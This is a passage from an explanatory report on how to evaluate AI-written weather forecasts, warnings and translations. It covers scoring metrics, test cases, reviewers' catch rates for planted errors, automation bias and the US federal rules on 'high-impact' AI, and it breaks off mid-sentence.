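A forecast is harder to score than an answer about alerts because there are many correct ways to write one. The Met Office's Shipping Forecast experiment scored forecasts by comparing exact words. Steele and colleagues used about 1,500 pairs of weather data and forecast text from December 2024 to February 2025, and set aside 15% for testing.

The researchers scored sea state, visibility, weather and wind separately, combining precision and recall as in the chatbot score in the previous section. The model that worked from a text summary of the data averaged 62%, and the one that worked from videos averaged 52%. Wind was among the video model's weakest subjects. Its wind forecasts scored 40%, compared with 57% for the text model's, and included only 32% of the forecasters' words.

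These are not the percentages of forecasts that were right. Suppose the forecaster wrote "occasionally severe gale 9 soon", and consider two drafts:

| Draft | Matching words | Extra words | Missing words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "severe gale 9 at times soon" | 4 | 2 | 1 | 73% |
| "occasionally severe gale 9 later" | 4 | 1 | 1 | 80% |

The first draft means almost the same as the original but breaks the Shipping Forecast's strict vocabulary rules. The second draft scores higher but could lead a skipper to think there is more time to reach harbour.

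Exact scoring was a reasonable choice for a forecast with such a fixed vocabulary. The researchers also tried a method that gives credit for words with similar meanings, but rejected it as too lenient. But exact scoring gives a model higher scores for memorising phrases. Training for longer than usual raised most of the scores, which the researchers think happened because the model had memorised the forecasters' word patterns.

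The comparison between the two models was also uneven, because the video model received only the middle of the range of possible outcomes for wind speed and visibility, while the text model received figures from near both ends. A forecaster given only the middle value would have little reason to write "occasionally gale 8", so the video model may have left out such phrases partly because it lacked the data.

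The test was probably easier than real use. The researchers shuffled the pairs before splitting them into training and test sets, so a model could have been trained on a pair from one sea area and tested on a similar pair from another area on the same day. Setting aside whole weeks for testing would avoid this. The data also covered only one winter and left out forecasts that grouped several sea areas.

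Both models came from Amazon's Nova 1.0 family, which is old by the standards of late 2026. The researchers also tried Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the text model, but it scored lower. Newer models may do much better, so the 62% and 52% figures are poor guides to what a weather service could achieve today.

In a better test, forecasters would compare the draft with the weather data the model received, to check whether the text is faithful, and later with the weather that occurred, to check whether the forecast was right. A model can accurately describe a wrong forecast, and a better writing model would not correct that error.

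### Scoring numbers, technical terms and weather systems

Several newer tests score particular parts of a forecast instead of its exact words. AFDBench, the set of NWS forecast discussions introduced earlier, includes a score for numbers: the share of two- and three-digit numbers in the forecaster's text that also appear in the model's. In the tests by Singh and colleagues, all the models scored about 13% or 14%, with or without further training.

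The score doesn't mean that 86% of the models' numbers were wrong, because each model received the forecast for only one moment, while a forecaster's discussion covers several days and may contain dozens of temperatures and wind speeds. The models could not have known most of these values. The score also ignores what a number refers to, so a temperature of 40 degrees in one text would match a gust of 40 miles per hour in the other.

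AFDBench's faithfulness score is also lenient. A third of it depends on whether any number in the text is within three degrees of the temperature in the data. If the data gave 68°F, a discussion that forecast 40°F and mentioned 70% humidity would still get full marks for temperature. The style score checks for 11 technical terms such as "trough" and "advection". Singh and colleagues acknowledge that no forecaster evaluated the texts. They tested only small models, on discussions from January to April, before the peak of the tornado season.

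A University of Virginia team tested whether models could explain the large weather patterns on a forecast map. Higgins, Mamalakis and Agarwal (2026), in *SynopticBench*, paired more than 1.3 million passages from NWS discussions with maps of the forecasts behind them. They also designed a score called SPACE, which looks for areas of high and low pressure in both texts and checks whether the same type appears in a related place. It multiplies two figures:

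SPACE = agreement on high and low pressure × share of the pressure systems that have a match

The second figure falls if the model invents a pressure system or leaves one out.

In one example, the NWS discussion for Columbia, South Carolina, described a ridge, an extended area of high pressure that often brings settled weather. The model's discussion described a trough, an area of low pressure that often brings rain or storms. It scored 0 on SPACE, but its usual text scores were close to those of a correct discussion. Higgins says in the UVA Environmental Institute's *Can AI Explain the Weather?* (2026) that "it's not enough for the language to sound plausible".

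The same faulty text also mentioned an inch of snow that the model could not have seen on the map. SPACE missed this because it was checking only pressure systems. Each new type of error needs its own check, and a weather service can write checks only for errors that somebody has thought of.

The team also tested a baseline that reused a random old discussion from the same office and month. When they pooled the texts from all the offices, this baseline scored 0.68 and no AI model beat it, though Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 0.67. For individual offices, the best specially trained model scored 0.26 and the baseline 0.20. Any test of a forecast generator should include a baseline like this, because reusing old text may score just as well as a model that seems to perform respectably.

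The choice of score could also reverse the ranking. Gemini 3.1 Pro came last on three of the four text-similarity scores but first when another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged the texts. Gemini 2.5 Flash is an older model from the same company, so it may have favoured a familiar style. Higgins and colleagues say human experts still need to evaluate the texts before anyone can be confident in these scores.

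*WeatherSyn* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers a more practical way to score a whole forecast. Experts listed the kinds of claim that a weather report can make about eight subjects, including temperature, wind and fronts. Software then extracted the claims from each report and compared them, so that differently worded claims such as "temperatures rebound" and "increasing temperatures" could match. Annotators corrected the extracted claims for all 1,292 test reports, and the software's uncorrected extractions scored 94% against the corrected versions.

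However, the researchers told each model which subjects to cover. That makes the scores easier to compare, but it hides a model's tendency to leave out a subject. A weather service using this method should let the model choose its subjects, as it would in real use, and have forecasters mark which omissions could be dangerous.

### Scoring translations

For the automatic route described earlier, the NWS needed a way to score translations that no human had edited. Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues chose five scores and rely mainly on two:

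- BLEU counts the words and short sequences of words that two texts have in common.
- COMET uses a neural network, a program that has learned from examples, to estimate how close two texts are in meaning.

A new warning has no human translation to compare the machine translation with, so the National Weather Service uses back translation. A second model translates the text back into English, and software compares the result with the original. The second model has no special training in weather terms because the agency wants a literal version that will expose problems, even if it reads badly.

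The NWS illustrates the method with the title "Tropical Weather Outlook":

| | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|
| Human translation | Perspectiva sobre las Condiciones del Tiempo en el Trópico | Aperçu des conditions météorologiques tropicales |
| Machine translation | Identical to the human version | Prévisions météorologiques tropicales |
| Back translation | Perspective on Weather Conditions in the Tropics | Tropical weather forecast |
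| BLEU (good above 50, bad below 15) | 6.6 | 0 |
| COMET (good above 0.7, bad below 0.3) | 0.72 | 0.94 |

The Spanish translation matches the human translation exactly but gets a bad BLEU score. The French translation changes "outlook" to "forecast", which may sound more certain, but its COMET score is well above that of the Spanish. By the agency's benchmarks, both translations fail on BLEU and pass on COMET.

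The scores are misleading because they compare the original English with an English back-translation, without assessing the Spanish or French. The Spanish translation lost marks because the second model translated "perspectiva" as "perspective", an error that Spanish readers would not see. The French translation fared better because its back-translation, "tropical weather forecast", differs from the original by only one word. Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues chose the phrase to show how the scores behave, and they warn that BLEU is unreliable on such short texts. Testing a full warning would give a fairer result, but the scores could still reflect errors in the back-translation.

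Before release, an agency can avoid that problem by having translators write reference translations for a sample of warnings. The software would then compare the generated Spanish with the translators' Spanish. Back translation is more useful for new warnings, which have no reference translation.

Back translation, which means translating a text back into its original language, can hide an error. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a study of farm machinery manuals, summarises earlier research in which a bad translation of the idiom "tit for tat" came back into English perfectly. The same can happen with weather terms. The NWS's Spanish model sometimes translated "watch" as "reloj" (wristwatch). A literal back translation of "reloj" is "watch", so a mistranslated "tornado watch" could come back into English looking correct.

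Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *AskQE*, estimated how often back-translation hides serious errors. They planted such errors in translations of COVID-19 information into five languages, then translated the texts back into English. Between 83% and 94% of the errors were still visible, depending on the language and type of error. The lowest figure was for omissions in Tagalog, about one in six of which disappeared. An AI model judged whether each error was visible, so these figures are approximate.

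A forecaster who does not speak the language may also misread the evidence. *Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) reports a study in which 73 people with little or no Spanish decided whether translations were safe to share. Half of the translations were safe, so guessing would have been right half the time. With a back translation, people made the right decision about 72% of the time, clearly more often than without one. They were generally better at recognising good translations than bad ones, although a safety check mainly needs to catch the bad ones.

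A table of questions and answers did about as well, at 77%. Software writes questions about the English text, answers them from both the original and the back translation, and shows the answers side by side. For a tornado warning, the questions could be where the tornado is, when the warning ends and what people should do. This draws the reviewer's attention to the facts that matter, but it still depends on the back translation.

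These checks are still needed despite improvements in scoring software. *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2022) found that the COMET metric was not sensitive enough to wrong numbers and names. *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (2026) found that the latest metrics still detected omissions and changes of meaning inconsistently. Classical Chinese texts are very different from flood warnings, but *Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection* (2026) cites earlier work on German and English in which strong metrics also had difficulty with names, units and dates.

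Ordinary software can compare the numbers and place names in a warning with those in its translation. It will flag some correct translations, because "3 pm" may become "15:00" and "15" may be written as a word. A list of accepted forms would prevent most of these needless flags.

Translation quality also varies between languages, and it collapsed for those with little training text, according to *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios* (2026). Models' ratings of how urgent a situation was changed with the language, while people's ratings stayed consistent. This matters for a language like Samoan, which has far less written text than Spanish. Fluent speakers should check that a translated warning is accurate and sounds as urgent as the English.

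### A test list for a warning service

A random sample of real days is the best way to estimate how often a service makes dangerous errors, but it will contain very few tornadoes and perhaps no broken data feeds. Testers therefore need another set of cases that they choose because they are difficult:

| Test | Cases to include | What the service should do |
|---|---|---|
| Rare extremes | Tornadoes, hurricanes and flash floods from the archive, and places with several alerts at once | Give a complete answer that starts with the most urgent danger |
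| Quiet days | Ordinary days in every season, including windy or wet ones with no alert | Keep alarms below the owner's limit |
| Missing data | A feed that is down, late or wrongly empty, and places outside the service's area | State that it could not check for alerts, and give an official source |
| Expired alerts | The same alert just before and just after it ends, and alerts that forecasters cancelled or extended | Use the latest version, and drop the alert when it ends |
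| Test alerts | Messages with a correct test label, and messages with contradictory labels | Never present a test as real, and follow the owner's rule for unclear messages |
| Place names | Places that share a name, invented places, and towns just outside the warning area | Name only real places that the alert covers |
| Numbers | Pairs of warnings that differ only in a time, a wind speed or a unit | Change that detail and nothing else that matters |
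| Each language | The same warnings in every language, including all the cases above | Meet the limit for dangerous errors in each language separately |

A warning feed that is empty by mistake needs particular care because it looks the same as a feed on a day with no warnings. The service can tell them apart only if the feed also shows when it last updated.

Archived warnings are the easiest source of extreme cases for testing, but developers may already have used them to train the model. Testers should keep some years or storms out of the training data. If too few real cases remain, forecasters can write realistic ones.

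Testers should keep the results from the difficult cases separate from those of the random sample. A service that fails 5% of the difficult cases does not necessarily get 5% of its everyday output wrong, and a failure on tornado warnings is unacceptable even if the service's everyday average is good.

To support a claim that fewer than 1% of translations contain dangerous errors, an agency needs to check 299 translations in each language and find no dangerous errors. For 12 languages, that is 3,588 translations. At five minutes each, checking them would take about 300 hours, or 25 hours per language. An agency that can find reviewers for only three languages could release translations in those languages first and use approved sentences for the other nine.

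## Choosing the reviewers and measuring what they catch

Most of the checks described so far depend on a person who can recognise a dangerous error. An agency checking 299 Samoan translations must find someone who reads Samoan, understands flash flood warnings and has 25 hours for the work. It must then measure how many dangerous errors that person would notice. This measurement is easy to skip, because a signature looks the same whether or not the reviewer read the text carefully.

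### Matching the expert to the product

| Expert | Products | Errors this person is best placed to find |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster | Forecasts, warnings and weather maps | The wrong hazard, place, time or strength, or a danger that the text leaves out |
| Bilingual specialist | Translations | A changed instruction, lost urgency, or a word that readers in one region do not use |
| Policy or legal specialist | Answers about tax, benefits and rights | A missing condition, an old rate or a wrong deadline |
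| Communication specialist | Anything the public will read | A correct sentence that readers misunderstand or never find |
| Evaluator | The test itself | Too few cases, a biased choice of questions or a lenient scoring rule |

One person rarely has all this expertise, and knowing a subject well can make it harder to read a text as the public does. San Juan's forecasters, for example, had no reason to suspect that "tronada" would confuse readers from Cuba or Mexico.

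The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations weather agency, treats forecasting and communicating as separate jobs. Its *Compendium of WMO Competency Frameworks* (2019) has one list of competencies for public forecasters and another for broadcasters and communicators. The WMO accepts that some communicators have no background in forecasting.

*Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) found a similar division when translators and experts in language technology corrected machine translations of specialised texts. Awkward style was the second most frequent type of error left in the experts' versions, but only the seventh in the translators'. This suggests that the choice of reviewer affects which errors remain. It doesn't prove that the translators' versions were safer, because the ranks don't show how many errors each group left.

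A small office can still give two roles to one person, as San Juan does with its bilingual forecasters. But each reviewer should state what their signature covers, because a translator can confirm that the Spanish matches the English without being able to judge whether the forecast is right.

### Three existing models of approval

Under the WMO model, approval applies to people. Public forecasters should have completed the Basic Instruction Package for Meteorologists, the WMO's standard course of study. They should also be able to monitor the weather, forecast it, warn of hazards, communicate with users and ensure the quality of the service. The WMO updated its compendium of competencies in November 2025. Not all the competencies are mandatory, and each weather service can adapt them.

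None of the five mentions AI-written text, although the last includes checking that forecasts and warnings are timely, complete and accurate. A forecaster who meets the standard knows enough to review a draft but may still miss an error in it. The frameworks are also still being extended. CREWS (2025), an international programme that funds early warning systems, reports that a workshop in Exeter in November 2025 began work on competencies for warnings about the weather's impact.

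England's health service has a model for approving software. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* explains that two standards, DCB0129 and DCB0160, require a clinical safety officer at the manufacturer of a health IT system and another at the organisation that uses it. The officer must be a senior clinician with a current professional registration and enough training in clinical risk management. Their work includes reviewing or developing two documents:

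- The hazard log lists the ways the product could harm a patient, the controls that reduce each risk and the risk that remains.
- The clinical safety case uses this evidence to argue that the system is safe for release.

A second officer is valuable because the same product can be safe in one place and dangerous in another. A doctors' practice has to reassess the risks the manufacturer identified for its own patients and staff. A weather service that buys a translation model could do the same, since the vendor may not know which local offices have nobody to review Spanish translations at night.

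The current versions of the standards date from 2018. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that health and care bodies must "have regard to" them, and that recent changes in the law would allow a future version to be mandatory. All 11 focus groups in the review identified AI governance as a gap. The consultation closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018).

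United Kingdom law requires companies to consult the patients a medicine leaflet is for, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) looks for evidence that those patients can use it. MHRA's *Best practice guidance on patient information leaflets* describes the usual test. The company decides which messages matter most for safety and writes open questions about them. It then gives the full-colour leaflet to participants, who must not be health professionals, and checks whether they can find and understand the answers.

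The target is for 90% of readers to find each answer and for 90% of those to understand it, which means 81% of all readers do both. The MHRA expects at least 16 of 20 readers to succeed. Each question has to pass separately, so good results on side effects cannot make up for confusion about the dose. The MHRA's assessors also decide for themselves which safety messages are essential, then check whether the company chose similar ones.

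A test with 20 readers is enough to expose bad wording, but it cannot show that nearly everyone understands a message. A message that only 60% of the public could use would still pass about one test in 20. The MHRA requires a new test after significant changes to the safety information or the layout, but not after a company adds a word or phrase to a section that has already passed. The MHRA approves only the English leaflet, although companies may provide translations with identical information. A warning service that borrows this method should test its warnings in every language it uses.

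| | WMO competencies | Clinical safety officer | Leaflet testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualification | Basic meteorology course and five areas of competence | Senior clinician with current registration and risk training | Likely readers, excluding health professionals |
| What the approval covers | A person's ability to do the job | A system and the way an organisation uses it | One leaflet, with its wording and layout |
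| Evidence | Performance against the criteria for each competence | Hazard log and clinical safety case | At least 16 of 20 readers succeed on each question |
| Rules in late 2026 | Updated in 2025, partly optional | 2018 standards apply while under review | The law requires consultation, but the method is flexible |

A generated service can use all three kinds of review. For a stock of sentences about tornadoes, a competent forecaster would approve the content, 20 likely readers would try to follow it in each language, and someone with a safety officer's training would examine what happens when the software picks the wrong sentence. The leaflet test is harder to apply to a chatbot because every answer is new. Readers could try a sample of its answers, but a good result would be weaker evidence about the next answer than it is about the next copy of a leaflet.

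The leaflet method itself may change, since MHRA's *Improving Patient Information* (2026) describes a project to modernise how patients receive this information.

The Association of Certified Meteorologists' *Statement on the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* is stricter. It supports using AI to help a meteorologist form an opinion, but the meteorologist must independently validate the AI's weather output in each work product and be able to explain how they judged its reliability. The statement concerns consulting and evidence in court, where an expert may have weeks to prepare. If the same rule applied to public warnings, an expert would have to approve every message, which is too slow for tornadoes. The rule would suit a storm report that an agency publishes months later.

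### What happens when doctors review AI drafts

In a 2025 study summarised in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, Biro and colleagues tested whether doctors catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. Twenty primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites each saw 18 patient messages with a drafted reply to each. The researchers had planted errors in four of the drafts and checked whether the doctors' edits removed them.

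On average, the 20 doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. Each of the four faulty drafts was missed by at least 13 doctors, and only one doctor corrected all four. Yet 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% agreed that they were safe to use.

No real patient was waiting for these replies, so the doctors may have been less careful than usual. However, more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, and the doctors would have had even less reason to stay alert if only one in 50 had been.

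Part of the explanation may be automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
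|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the best group read fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. A forecaster who has approved hundreds of good drafts is in a similar position to these radiologists after their first ten mammograms.

Training in AI may not solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan in which doctors diagnosed six cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's suggestions. According to Patel in the newsletter AI-Rx, those whose suggestions contained errors in three cases scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those who received only correct suggestions. Both groups had AI help, so the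 trial measures the damage from wrong advice and cannot show whether the doctors would have done better alone.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research in which people deferred to an AI more when its answers were harder to verify. Explanations from the AI did not reliably help, and sometimes made people trust wrong answers more. This is another reason for a weather office to put the source data beside the draft, rather than an AI-written explanation that the forecaster would also have to check.

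Evidence from cardiology is more encouraging. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial in which general cardiologists worked with an AI model called AMIE. They found clinically significant invented information in 6.5% of its responses. The study concluded that cardiologists usually spot such information, and that assessments made with AMIE contained fewer errors overall. However, the 6.5% counts only what the cardiologists reported, so it leaves out anything they missed. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting errors, because they then know how many there are to find.

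Catch rates from other experiments vary widely. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, collected several of them:

| Reviewers | Task | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Primary care doctors | Errors in AI-drafted replies to patients | About a quarter to a third |
| Clinicians with the source document beside them | Omissions | 50.4% |
| Twelve radiologists | Missing words that a reader could detect from the text alone | 61.8% on average, from 42% to 92% |

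These are different tasks, so the table doesn't prove that the source document caused the improvement. The reviewers were also all medical staff, and a forecaster checking a short warning could do better or worse. But an agency would be very optimistic to assume a 90% catch rate without measuring it.

### Why omissions need their own check

*From Process to Evidence* (2026), which concerns legal documents, argues that review cannot reliably find omissions, even in principle, because the reviewer would have to repeat the research. The argument is strong for open-ended work but applies less to a translation, because the English source contains everything the Spanish should. According to Fox and colleagues, the doctors in the planted-error study also caught omissions about as often as other errors.

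AI reviewers have a clearer weakness in detecting missing facts. Fox and colleagues, whose lead author works for a company that runs automated judges, removed single facts from medical notes and asked AI models to identify the faulty notes. Most of the models handled added or altered facts well but did little better than chance on omissions. They improved when they first listed the facts that the consultation established and then looked for each one in the note. The better of the two methods flagged only 36.9% of notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete ones.

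A human reviewer can use the same procedure. For a flood warning, the forecaster would list the place, the start and end times, the expected depth and the instruction to move to higher ground. They should make this list from the original data or the English warning before opening the draft, so that the draft does not influence what they look for.

### What one or two reviewers let through

Suppose a service produces 500 drafts a day and 2% contain a dangerous error. That makes 10 dangerous drafts. If the reviewer has a catch rate of 60%, the number still dangerous after review is

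500 × 0.02 × (1 − 0.6) = 4

A second reviewer with the same catch rate reduces this to 4 × 0.4 = 1.6, but only if the two miss errors independently, meaning the second is as likely to catch an error the first missed as any other error.

This is unlikely, even if the two never speak to each other, because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose half of the dangerous errors are obvious, such as a nonsensical place name, and each reviewer catches 90% of them. The other half are subtle, such as a plausible wrong time, and each reviewer catches 30%. The average catch rate is still 60%, but after two reviews, 0.05 obvious errors and 2.45 subtle ones remain each day, or 2.5 in total.

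| Review | Dangerous drafts released each day |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| One reviewer who catches a third, like the doctors | 6.7 |
| One reviewer who catches 60% | 4 |
| Two reviewers who miss the same errors | 4 |
| Two reviewers, with half the errors subtle | 2.5 |
| Three reviewers, with half the errors subtle | 1.7 |
| Two reviewers who miss errors independently | 1.6 |

When some errors are subtle, three reviewers do slightly worse than the simple formula predicts for two. Adding a different kind of check may therefore be more worthwhile than adding another person to do the same job. For example, the automatic comparison of numbers and place names described in the previous section should find many of the plausible but wrong times that people overlook.

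Different AI reviewers also miss partly different errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71 and the worst found 30, while all the systems together found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, so adding more AI reviewers would not have replaced a checklist. Litvak did not count false alarms, and combining the systems' findings would also combine their false alarms.

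Even 1.6 dangerous drafts a day may be too many. Under the earlier limit of 0.05%, this service could release only one dangerous draft every four days. A single reviewer would need to catch 97.5% of dangerous drafts to meet that limit, far more than the average in any of the experiments above. With a 60% catch rate, the service would meet it only if no more than 0.125% of drafts were dangerous before review. The drafts therefore have to be nearly safe enough before review, because the reviewer removes only a little more than half of the remaining risk.

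### Can human review make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, who studies algorithms at the University of Michigan, surveyed 40 policies that prescribe human oversight and found two flaws. First, people are mostly unable to do the overseeing the policies expect. Second, the policies legitimise faulty systems, because a government can point to the human overseer without fixing the system. The agency and the vendor can then blame that person when something goes wrong.

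Time pressure is part of the problem. Hindi (2025) notes in *Green* that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. The Berkman Klein Center's *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (2021) quotes an article co-written by Green that warns against treating even "meaningful" human involvement as an antidote to harm.

Imperfect review helps if the system would have been released anyway. A doctor who catches a third of the errors protects a third of the patients who would have received them. But review can leave the public worse off if it persuades the owner to accept a weaker system. Suppose an owner can choose between two systems that each write 500 drafts a day. In the better one, 0.5% of drafts are dangerous, so without review 2.5 a day would go out. In the weaker one, 2% are dangerous, so a reviewer who catches 60% of those 10 drafts lets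 4 through, all with a reviewer's signature.

A better reply is that some kinds of review do work. The cardiology trial supports this, but only for specialists working on their own subject. Green was also writing about algorithms that support government decisions. An official who reviews a prediction about a person may have no way of knowing whether it is right, while a translator can compare two texts line by line. But having the source text does not ensure that reviewers catch errors. In the planted-error study, doctors had the patient's message in front of them and still missed most of the faulty replies.

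Green's proposal still allows for human reviewers. Before adopting a system, agencies would have to justify using an algorithm, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review. The accountable owner can follow the same order by first deciding whether the unreviewed drafts are good enough to be worth reviewing, then measuring the reviewers' catch rate. Without that measurement, the owner should assume that review catches nothing when estimating how many dangerous errors will reach the public.

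### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

An agency can run its own version of the doctors' experiment during normal work:

1. Experts collect dangerous errors that the model made in testing, including omissions.
2. Software inserts them into copies of real drafts and mixes the copies into the review queue at unpredictable times.
3. The software blocks every planted draft from release, whatever the reviewer does with it.
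4. The evaluator counts the planted errors that the reviewer corrected, and the correct passages that the reviewer changed or rejected.
5. The reviewer sees the results soon afterwards, with the missed errors marked.

Counting needless changes is important because a reviewer who rejects every draft has a perfect catch rate. Reviewers should know that the agency plants errors, but not when.

If an agency planted five errors a day, it would have planted 100 after 20 working days. If reviewers caught 60 of them, the true catch rate would probably be between 50% and 70%. Each reviewer's catch rate would be much less certain, so the agency should be slow to judge anyone by a month's figures. Five a day would also keep the queue realistic, because it would raise the share of dangerous drafts that reviewers see from 2% to only about 3%.

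The agency can also use planted errors to test whether two reviewers' misses are independent. If they are, and each reviewer catches 60%, about 16 of 100 planted errors should get past both. In the example with subtle errors, about 25 would. The agency can use the figure it measures instead of multiplying the two miss rates.

Nobody should plant errors among live tornado warnings, where even a few wasted seconds matter. Forecasters can instead review saved warnings in a drill, with several arriving at once as they would in a real outbreak. The agency can also use the drill to measure what share of errors forecasters catch under pressure, which it needs for the earlier calculation of whether review is worth the delay.

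### How much one person can review

Reading time limits what a reviewer can find. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this on an AI reviewer by limiting how many facts it could look up, with 25 faulty drafts at each limit. The reviewer caught none without lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. People may not follow the same pattern, but someone with time to check one fact will probably catch fewer faulty drafts than someone who can check nine.

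Reviewing 500 drafts a day at three minutes each takes 25 hours. If each reviewer can manage five hours of close reading a day, the agency needs five reviewers, or ten if two people read each draft. If only two reviewers split the drafts, each draft would get 72 seconds. The agency would still have a signature for every draft, so the shortage would not appear in its records.

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that doctors may spend more time editing AI replies than they would need to write their own. The study used 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care doctors at a rural health system. Forecasters in San Juan, by contrast, became much faster with AI drafts. An agency should time its own staff with and without the drafts, because review that takes longer than writing defeats the purpose of the service.

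The agency should set the workload limit by planting errors in drafts and measuring how many reviewers catch at different speeds. If the catch rate is acceptable at 20 drafts an hour and falls sharply at 30, the limit should be 20. When more drafts arrive, the agency can call in another reviewer, delay the least urgent products or use sentences that have already been approved. Asking the same person to read faster would lower the catch rate on the busiest days, when many people depend on the service.

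### Independence and agreement

A reviewer who helped build the service knows what it was meant to do and may read that meaning into a draft. They may also want the service to succeed. People outside the team should therefore score the release test and measure the catch rate, and they should not report to the manager who promised the launch date. In the alert replay study, the same person built the system and labelled its errors, which left the zero result open to doubt. The Canadian tax agency's own evaluators had not built the helpline, but they were still far more generous than the outside auditors.

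When two people review the same draft, the second should not see the first one's corrections until both have finished. Otherwise the second may check only the passages that the first one marked.

Reviewers also need to agree on what counts as a dangerous error. The raw share of agreement can mislead when dangerous errors are rare. Suppose two experts label 100 answers and each marks 10 as dangerous, but only five of these are the same answers. They agree on 90 of the 100. Yet two people who each marked 10 at random would agree on about 82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

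kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The chance-corrected agreement here is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Of the 15 answers that at least one expert called dangerous, only five were called dangerous by both.

Even qualified people can disagree this much. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which ten clinicians judged whether an automated reviewer's flags were genuine, and their agreement was only 0.24 on a similar scale. Results can also vary widely with the wording of the criterion. In another study they cite, an AI judge found invented information in 35.2% of 100 medical notes under one definition and 9.1% of the same notes under another.

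Written rules help graders agree. When Fox and colleagues asked AI models to grade how important each medical fact was, one pair of models reached a kappa of 0.18 without written rules, and a different pair, grading different facts, reached 0.66 with them. Because the models and facts differed, the rules may not explain the whole improvement. Before a release test, two experts should each label about 50 answers, discuss every disagreement and add their decisions to the rules. They should then label new answers to see whether agreement has improved. If one expert still calls an answer dangerous and the other does not, it should count as dangerous until a third person decides.

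### The power to refuse release

Reviewers should be able to stop a dangerous draft as well as comment on it. A reviewer who approves individual messages needs a button that holds a message without anyone else's permission. When a whole system is up for approval, the evaluator and the subject expert should each be able to refuse release if the service misses a limit the owner set beforehand. The accountable owner may need the final word in an emergency, but should have to put any decision to overrule a refusal in writing, with reasons and under their own name.

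Reviewers also need a ready alternative to a draft they reject. A forecaster who must choose between a doubtful Spanish warning and none has a strong reason to approve the doubtful one, and may be right to do so. With a stock of approved Spanish sentences, the forecaster can reject the draft and still warn people.

An agency can test the expert's power to refuse a release by rehearsing a refusal. A week before a planned launch, the evaluator gives the project team mock results that clearly exceed the limit for dangerous errors. The expert refuses release, and everyone follows the procedure as if the results were real. If managers respond by asking for a different expert or a looser limit, the owner needs to fix that problem before any real release depends on the expert's signature.

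## What governments and weather organisations require before release

The law seldom requires an agency to give its reviewers the power to refuse a release, although the agency can choose to. Governments wrote most of their AI rules to protect people from automated decisions, such as the refusal of a benefit. A warning or a chatbot's answer is not a decision of this kind, although it may lead someone to drive into floodwater. An agency therefore first needs to check whether a rule covers its service. If it does, the agency needs to know what evidence the rule requires, who must approve the release and what happens if the agency breaks the rule.

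Suppose an agency wants to release a chatbot that gives flood advice. People ask whether their area is at risk tonight and what they should do, and the chatbot answers from official guidance and current warnings, without anyone reading the answers first.

### The United States: "high-impact" uses

The memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), usually called M-25-21, sets the rules for federal agencies. Vought directs the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The memorandum's main safeguards apply only to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety.

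Floods clearly concern safety, but it is less clear what counts as "decisions or actions". The memorandum's list of uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact refers to an agency's own decision or action. Someone who leaves home because of a chatbot's answer is making their own decision. But issuing a warning is an agency action, and if software writes the warning and nobody reads it before release, that action is based almost entirely on the AI output.

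The list includes safety-critical functions of emergency services, which might cover warnings, though it doesn't mention them. It includes translation only when the response is legally binding or the exchange directly informs an agency's decision or action. A forecaster decides to issue a tornado warning before the software translates it, so the NWS translations probably fall outside that category. However, the list is not exhaustive, and an agency can still find that a use meets the general definition.

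Agencies have tended to read the definition narrowly. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) advised agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact. OPM argued that an official who independently reviews and adopts the AI's work supplies a separate justification for the decision. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that this reasoning can exempt a tool from the safeguards even when it strongly influences the outcome, and noted that many agencies had reasoned similarly about their other uses of AI.

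An official's review may keep a hiring tool out of the high-impact category, but that argument is little help for a flood chatbot whose answers no official reads before release. An agency would be wise to treat the chatbot as high-impact, even if it could make a legal case against doing so.

It would then have to do the following before release:

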